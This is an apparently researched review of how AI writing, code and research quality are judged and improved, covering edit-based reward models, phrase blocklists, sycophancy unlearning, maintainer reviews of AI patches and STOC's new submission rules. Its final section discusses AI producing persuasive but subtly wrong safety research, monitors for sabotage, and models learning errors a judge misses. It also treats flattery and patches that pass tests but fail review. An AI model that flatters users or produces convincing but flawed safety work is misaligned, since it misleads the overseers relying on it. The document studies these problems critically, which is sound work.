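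Some evidence suggests that the gap partly reflects real quality. Two people compared texts that scored high with the full model but low on the criteria with texts whose two scores were closer. They noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, and saw overused idioms as a negative sign. A judge that reads one story at a time can't tell whether a twist is overused, but the full model has trained on thousands of the forum's stories and may have learned which ideas are. If so, a judge might do better if it could read other stories from the forum.

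### OpenAI drops much of its style guidance

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version, which included sections on being approachable and using an appropriate style, with default guidance on formatting such as bullet points. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance.

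OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This applies to writing too. A rule in favour of bullet points helps with a packing list but would ruin a eulogy, and no set of rules can cover every case in between.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed more than style. The old version had whole sections telling models to love humanity and be curious, and he would rather have seen these become more prominent. Curiosity probably affects how a model writes, for example by leading it to pick an unexpected detail over a stock one, so a developer can't easily separate style from character.

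Even after the change, OpenAI could still use detailed style rubrics in training, because the Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave rather than how it trains them. If it doesn't use rubrics, the models have to learn good judgement from examples or from people's choices, along with the biases those contain.

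## Which training methods have made the writing better?

Writers can often repair a paragraph even when they can't say exactly what is wrong with it. Since 2024, researchers have trained models on such repairs, on comparisons between whole stories, and on lists of phrases to avoid. Most report an improvement, but they usually compare the trained model only with an earlier version of itself, and they often use a model to grade the writing.

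### Learning from a writer's edits

In ordinary preference data, two answers may differ in dozens of ways and both be poor, yet the rater has to pick one. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had writers edit a single answer instead. The original and edited versions differ only where the writer changed something, and the edited version counts as better.

In one study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 answered requests that were each written to match a paragraph from published fiction or non-fiction. Eighteen professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 answers, using seven categories of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. No model wrote clearly better than the other two.

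In one example, the model was asked to write about meals with a father at a restaurant called Miyako's. It wrote that "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks", which the writer replaced with "we have our father-daughter dinner". The model also wrote that the chef's nod acknowledged "our consistency without words". The writer instead explained that the two had been coming for two years, since the mother died.

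In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,000 edited paragraphs. Each paragraph yields four training examples. Two show the original and the edited version, once in each order, and the reward model has to pick the edited one. The other two each show one version alone with its quality score out of 10. A paragraph about a rainstorm, for example, scored 3.3 before editing and 7.0 after. Unlike comparisons, these scores can record that both versions are poor.

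Edits like the one about Miyako's could also teach a policy to invent personal details, such as the dead mother, who wasn't in the request. This is fine in fiction, but the policy might also invent a childhood when writing a eulogy for someone's grandmother.

The researchers tested the reward model on five collections of pairs. The table compares its accuracy with that of two OpenAI models that judged the pairs without special training.

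| Pairs | Edit-trained reward model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors and AI imitations | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| New Yorker stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Published authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Website visitors' choices between AI answers | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

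Much of the ten-point lead over o3 comes from the first row, where Pangram's AI detector scores 100% simply by identifying the AI text. Without that row, the averages are 67.9% for the reward model and 63.5% for o3. The reward model still had a large advantage on edited drafts, the kind of text it was trained on. It was no better than chance at predicting what website visitors liked, so it seems to have learned the taste of trained writers and little about anyone else's.

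To see whether the scores could improve a text, the researchers also trained GPT-4o and Llama to find weak phrases and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts, the model wrote 20 revisions and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions from best (1) to worst (3). The drafts averaged 2.26, randomly chosen revisions 2.09 and the reward model's picks 1.58. About three-quarters of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among revisions.

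When two versions scored within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the gap exceeded three points, the figure rose to 80%. Every version came from a model, so prejudice against AI authorship can't explain the ranking. But picking one revision out of 20 is a weak test of whether the reward model has faults to exploit. Training a policy against the scores would have been a much harder test, and the researchers didn't do that.

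Some AI writing may be weak because the model has too little to write about. In a test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, models given a request of about 30 words had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6. With 150 to 200 words of detail, the newest models tested reached about 7. The higher scores make the models look better than they are, because the details were often more than half as long as the paragraph the models had to write. Still, someone who wants a better eulogy can get part of the way by telling the model more about the person who died.

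### Training against a judge that explains itself

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using a generative reward model as the judge. They began with over 4,000 pairs of stories in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write them. They kept about 1,400 explanations for which Gemini picked the same story as the screenwriter, regardless of which story came first.

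After learning to imitate these explanations, the judge was trained on the remaining pairs and on pairs where several AI models agreed, with a reward for each correct verdict. On 500 new pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The policy was a large Qwen model that had already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. It wrote several continuations of a story from the same outline. The judge compared each with one chosen at random from the group, and a continuation received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. People then compared the policy's continuations with those of three rivals on 300 new prompts.

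| Rival | Policy won | Tied | Policy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained with a score-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These are some of the best results for reinforcement learning on stories because people compared the stories. But Li and colleagues don't mention hiding which model wrote each story, and their policy, unlike Gemini, was specialised for this kind of task.

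The researchers credit the judge's written reasoning for the win over the score-only reward model. But that reward model agreed with the screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. The result therefore shows that a policy learns more from a more accurate judge, but not that reasoning made the judge more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the judges that answered without reasoning usually trained the better-rated policies.

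*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that writes criteria for each request, such as warmth and brevity for a greeting card, then picks the better of two answers. The judge learned from LitBench's Reddit votes and from preferences between short Chinese greetings. The model being trained gets 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss. It loses 5 points if it plans before writing a short text or fails to plan a long one, and up to 5 more for an unsuitable length.

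The penalty for planning is larger than the difference between winning and losing, so a winning poem written from a plan scores −3, lower than the −2 for a losing poem written without one. The eight-billion-parameter policy learned to choose the right approach in 91.4% of test cases, up from 74.5%. It was rewarded directly for making this choice, though Wei and colleagues call it an emergent ability.

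The same policy's score on WritingBench, a general writing test, rose from 77.11 to 82.42 out of 100, and the share of its greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. However, no human readers compared the texts, and the grading closely resembled the training. WritingBench's AI grader writes criteria for each request, as in training, and the greetings test comes from the collection that helped train the judge.

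### Giving unusual stories more weight

Verbalized sampling can recover some of a model's lost variety without changing the model. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, try to stop training from removing it. They used Reddit stories, with upvotes as the sign of quality, and changed the DPO loss for each pair to

loss = −δ log σ(βΔ)

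As before, Δ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the winning story. The new term, δ, is the winning story's average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. The model therefore learns more from a popular story that differs from the others than from one that resembles them.

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a dog on the moon. In 100 comparisons, readers choose a story about a lonely dog 60 times and one about a dog that sells moon dust 40 times. But the moon-dust stories are three times as different from the rest, so their 40 wins count as 120 against the lonely dog's 60, a preference of two to one. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy would then raise their odds about a thousandfold. The method can thus favour a kind of story that readers like slightly less, but it should still increase variety overall because stories can be unusual in many different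 ways.

In practice, quality seems to have suffered little. The best model, with eight billion parameters, produced stories about as varied as the human ones and close in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A human evaluation against GPT-4o and ordinary DPO supported this result. Quality did fall when there were too few stories for each prompt, probably because a story's distance from two or three others is a poor measure of its originality. Chung and colleagues could prevent this by adjusting the loss or training only on good stories.

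Chung and colleagues measured variety in meaning and style, which may miss sameness in how a story unfolds. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that training designed to preserve diversity still narrowed the types of opening and the ways emotion rises and falls. A model could write stories about a dog, a lighthouse and a divorce that all move from grief to quiet acceptance. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that shifts in theme and feeling are part of the task in fiction, so training shouldn't treat them as noise.

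Another approach is to give the model more variety to begin with. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a base model further on creative writing before reinforcement learning. The resulting model doesn't follow instructions well, so the researchers add back the difference between an instruction-trained model's weights and the base model's, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the usual training to restore. This approach fits the evidence from Olmo 3, which lost most of its variety when it learned from example answers.

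### Suppressing overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) use no judgements of quality for training. They count how often a model uses each word or phrase and divide that by its frequency in human writing. Common words such as "my" are removed before phrases are counted. For a small Gemma model, the ratio was 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" and 85,513 for "Elara", which is so high partly because hardly any human author uses the name.

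Their first tool works while the model is writing. When a listed phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and has the model choose again. It multiplies the old probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. If "Elara" had a 60% chance and s is 0.1, its chance falls to about 13%. At low strengths, the model can still write "tapestry" for a user who asks about tapestries. But the backtracking cuts writing speed by 69% to 96%.

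The second tool trains the model to avoid the listed phrases. Each training example stops just before one of them. For a story that stops at "Once upon a time, Princess", training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops widening the gap once an alternative is far enough ahead, and penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. Ordinary DPO raises only one alternative at a time and has no such protection.

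This training removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases and kept a quality score within 1% of its starting value. DPO removed about 80% of the phrases and lowered the score by 6 to 15 points. GPT-5 assigned the scores using a rubric that covers formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality.

The unchanged score is good evidence that the method does little damage. It also counts slightly against the method, because removing nearly all of the worst clichés didn't raise GPT-5's ratings. Either the clichés have little effect on those ratings, or they weren't the main problem with the stories.

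Critics can fairly object that a blocklist treats the symptoms. A model barred from naming a princess Elara may call her Freya and still have her vanish from the same cold side of the bed. Removing one habit can also leave the others in place, as happened when Claude Opus 5.5 nearly stopped using em dashes. But if readers are mainly tired of seeing the same phrases, spreading the model's choices over several names does address their complaint.

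### Less flattery and more creativity

In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Ling, Kong and colleagues reported that models wrote better stories after training that included no stories. They told small Llama and Qwen models to be sycophantic and collected their answers to 400 prompts, most of them from users with strong opinions. They then removed the instruction and trained each model to make those answers less likely. Flattering answers often open with a phrase like "You are absolutely right!", and a model could satisfy the training just by dropping that phrase. To prevent this, the researchers gave the first 15 tokens of each answer at most a tenth of the normal weight.

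The retrained Llama's stories beat the original model's in 88.2% of comparisons, and Qwen's in 70.45%. The judge was another small Qwen model, trained to predict Reddit votes. Neither writing model had trained on that judge's verdicts, so neither could have learned to write what it scores highly. This makes the result more credible than a high score from the judge that supplied the reward.

When a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored stories against a rubric, the improvement was much smaller. Llama's score rose from 40.20 to 41.99 and Qwen's from 31.06 to 34.23. Among the three unlearning methods tried on Llama, the one with the highest rubric score had the lowest win rate. The two graders evidently measure different things, and without human readers it is hard to say which is more reliable.

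It is also unclear whether less flattery caused the change. Across 30 saved versions of Llama, sycophancy and creativity had a correlation of −0.96, but two measures that change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. Flattery also fell much less in a more natural test. When users suggested wrong answers to trivia questions, Llama went along with them 38.7% of the time, down from 41.0%, and Qwen 56.5%, down from 63.6%.

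The researchers checked whether unlearning anything at all would help. In most cases it didn't, and some alternatives ruined the stories. Greater variety may explain part of the gain for Llama, whose word choices became much less predictable. But Qwen's became slightly more predictable, and its stories still won. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause.

### How far human readers confirm the gains

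People compared the results for the edited drafts, the reinforcement learning on story outlines and the extra weight for unusual stories. The evidence for *UniCreative*, phrase suppression and reduced flattery comes from AI graders alone. *UniCreative*'s graders are closely related to its training signal. The graders for the other two methods are not, but they may still share tastes with the models they grade.

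The clearest blind test with human readers is still the imitation experiment, in which trained writers and ordinary readers both preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o's excerpts. The fine-tuning used no reward model or preference data, and it is the only method here whose output readers preferred to new writing by trained humans, though only in short passages.

It is hard to tell how much of this research has reached the most widely used models. In *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, Fogarty (2026) quotes Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator, who thinks models have become worse at writing since 2024 and 2025. He blames the rewards that make them good at code, and expects the major laboratories to put coding first whenever they have to choose. Friedman offers no measurements and was inviting startups to apply for funding to fix the problem, but his explanation resembles the one Clark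 and colleagues gave for dense prose.

The leading laboratories have said more in 2026 about removing habits than about improving prose. OpenAI explained how it removed the reward behind its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and Anthropic has published an instruction against mannered prose. Neither publication includes a blind test of whether readers prefer the newer writing.

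## What separates good work from filler in code and research?

Code seems much easier to judge than stories, because a developer can run a program and check its answers. Training can then reward a model for passing tests, without relying on anyone's taste. But ordinary tests don't measure how hard the program will be for other people to read and change later.

### Two patches that pass the same tests

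Suppose a shop decides to give its members 10% off. Its website works out prices in three places: the basket, the invoice and the refund page. Two programmers each write a patch, or proposed change to the code. Both patches check that the customer is a member and that the membership hasn't expired, then take off 10%.

The first programmer puts these steps in one six-line function and adds a line to each page to call it. The second copies the six lines into each page, but happens to write the discount on the refund page as `price - price / 10` instead of `price * 0.9`. Both patches pass the tests, which check that a member pays £90 for a £100 order, sees £90 on the invoice and gets £90 back.

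A year later, the shop raises the discount to 15% and asks a new programmer to make the change. With the first patch, she edits one number. If she forgets to update the refund test, it fails, so she notices. With the second patch, she searches for 0.9, finds two copies and misses the third. The refund test still checks for £90, so it passes, and the shop starts refunding £90 on orders that cost £85.

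The risk grows with the number of copies. If she has a 5% chance of overlooking each copy, she will miss at least one of three about 14% of the time and at least one of seven about 30% of the time.

Duplicated code can be the better choice, though. If a shop's refunds will soon follow their own rules, separate copies may be easier to change than a shared function full of exceptions. Choosing between them means guessing what the shop will want next, which is a matter of taste. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post for the software company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) lists both duplicates and unnecessary abstractions as faults of working code. He also finds that AI judges rarely measure such faults well.

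If a patch that copies code and one that doesn't both pass the tests, a reward for passing tests gives them the same score. That reward alone won't stop a model that tends to copy code from doing so.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Software then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests, one that should start passing and one that should still pass.

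METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide which patches to merge into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 problems. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

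Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the models' true rates are lower. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 points, because it comes from only 47 patches. The adjusted rate for the model in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

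The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's standards. Others broke other code or failed to solve the problem, so part of the gap comes from errors that the tests missed. The models also had only one attempt each, while human programmers can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable patches.

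Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works. This seems to have mattered little in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

Those models are now more than a year old. A newer test comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks largely by itself). In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, which cover style and the scope of the change as well as correctness. A patch that fails any criterion they consider essential scores zero.

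On Cognition's harder *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch can meet every essential criterion and still lose points on others, so these scores aren't merge rates. But if no patch can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts. Rubrics probably suit code better than fiction, since Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured nearly 90% of the predictable preference in code.

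In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the patches he receives involve AI. He writes that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right within a year.

A maintainer's acceptance of a patch doesn't guarantee its quality. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' patches had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human patches needed one, about 15% of the agents' patches would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

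Maintainers' standards may be changing too. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agents, so working with agents doesn't seem to be the cause. Still, more permissive reviews mean that a merged patch may be weaker evidence of quality than it used to be.

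### Code that an agent keeps extending

The shop's second patch caused trouble only when somebody had to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents write code that causes them the same trouble later. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. In one, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, then adds more complex kinds of search. At each step, the agent receives a new request and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

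None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of steps. That figure is low partly because tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. It reached 28.1% when only the tests for each new step counted.

The researchers also measured two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It gives each function a mass:

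mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of decisions in the function plus one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5.

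Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The function handled each of seven options with two nearly identical blocks of code, and the agent never wrote a shared function for them.

Across 473 human-written Python projects, average verbosity was 0.19 and average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents. But many of the human projects are large and mature, while the agents were building small programs from scratch, and a new feature changes a small program much more. The agents were also told that solving the task was all they needed to do. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems.

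Other instructions produced tidier code, as the results for GPT-5.5 show.

| Instruction | Steps that passed every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just solve the task | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Avoid a list of bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Write a plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is 11 steps out of 196, so it may be partly chance. For most models, the code started cleaner but still got worse as the agent added features.

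It is less clear that the untidiness did harm within these tests. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next step (−0.02) and only a weak one with what that step cost (0.17). Program length correlated more strongly with cost (0.50). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source, describes two other studies with similar findings. Agents did worse when they built on code by other agents, but standard measures of untidiness didn't explain why. In one study, the disadvantage largely disappeared when the inherited code still passed its earlier tests.

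Hidden errors may therefore matter more to the next agent than ugly code does. Ugly code may hurt people more, since they read more slowly, but these studies measured the effects on agents. SlopCodeBench also has at most eight steps per problem, and the newest models tested on it, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are no longer current.

### A correct proof that its authors can't explain

Mathematics has a stricter test than code, because a proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't. But a proof can be correct and still not be worth reading. A program could correctly prove that 1 + 2 = 3, that 1 + 3 = 4 and so on forever.

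STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. They blame AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The count doesn't show how many of the papers are poor, and some may be excellent.

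STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The call for papers allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Under STOC's instructions, a human author must be visible and give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

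Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and 1,665 of them would run for at least 555 hours. The requirement may help mainly by making submission take more effort, because an author who can generate a paper in an afternoon still has to learn enough to talk about it for 20 minutes.

A recorded talk is an imperfect test of understanding, because nobody can interrupt with a question and the author can rehearse a script that AI wrote. It may also count against good researchers who speak badly. A paper that its authors can't explain may still contain a valuable proof, which other people could study and explain later. Rejecting such a paper makes more sense for a conference than for an archive, because people go to STOC partly to hear about new work and ask about it.

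### Alignment research that looks convincing

Some AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers hope that AI will do much of this research. Abram Demski argues that AI may produce safety methods that look convincing but are subtly wrong, and that developers may adopt them and build more powerful systems. John Wentworth describes a similar failure, in which a lab finds out too late that its solution doesn't work.

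This could happen without any system trying to deceive anyone. In Demski's scenario, the system offers the best method it has, rather than hiding a flaw it knows about. Training rewarded it for answers that people found convincing, so it became persuasive faster than it became accurate. He compares this to watching a developer try an AI tool for building software. The tool seemed like magic on simple examples, but the developer's excitement faded over the next few hours. Demski expects later systems to keep up a good impression for weeks or months.

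Demski argues that a system this unreliable could still make AI more powerful, and so the danger could still arise, because people can quickly test whether an idea improves a model's performance but not whether a safety method will keep working. Suppose a system proposes 100 ideas of each kind, and 10 of each are sound. Quick experiments might let through 9 sound ideas for improving performance and 1 bad one. Reviewers who judge the safety ideas by reading them might accept 9 sound ones and 18 bad ones. The system would then speed up AI development while two-thirds of the accepted safety methods were wrong.

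Critics also doubt the remedy, arguing that if poor research comes from weak AI, improving the research means making AI more capable, which could bring dangerous systems closer just as quickly. Demski accepts that the work would speed up both better research and dangerous systems, but expects developers to race ahead anyway, and would rather they did so with systems that will answer "I don't know". How much that helps depends on whether developers would slow down when they got this answer.

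Reviewers can reduce the risk by checking research in pieces. Suppose a paper claims that a monitor catches 99% of an AI system's attempts at sabotage. Reviewers can rerun the code, check the statistics and look up the references. But if one model wrote all the test attempts, the 99% figure may not hold for other kinds of attempts. Every piece would still be correct, so a reviewer would have to notice that the test left out those other kinds.

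Developers can also train better judges. They could plant errors in sound papers, record where they are, and reward a judge for finding them. The judge would get good at finding the kinds of error that people thought to plant. A research model trained against that judge would learn to avoid those errors, but it might also learn to make others that the judge misses. People can't provide reliable training labels where nobody can yet tell sound work from unsound.

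Experiments can expose errors that readers missed, as when Lamparth and colleagues found that a published correction for length bias had overcorrected. People did that research, so plausible but flawed safety work doesn't come only from AI. The error was fairly easy to find because the reward models already existed and anyone could rerun them. Experiments give much weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, or about behaviour that appears only outside tests. A safety method could work on every current model but fail on a more capable one, and developers might not find out until they already relied on it.
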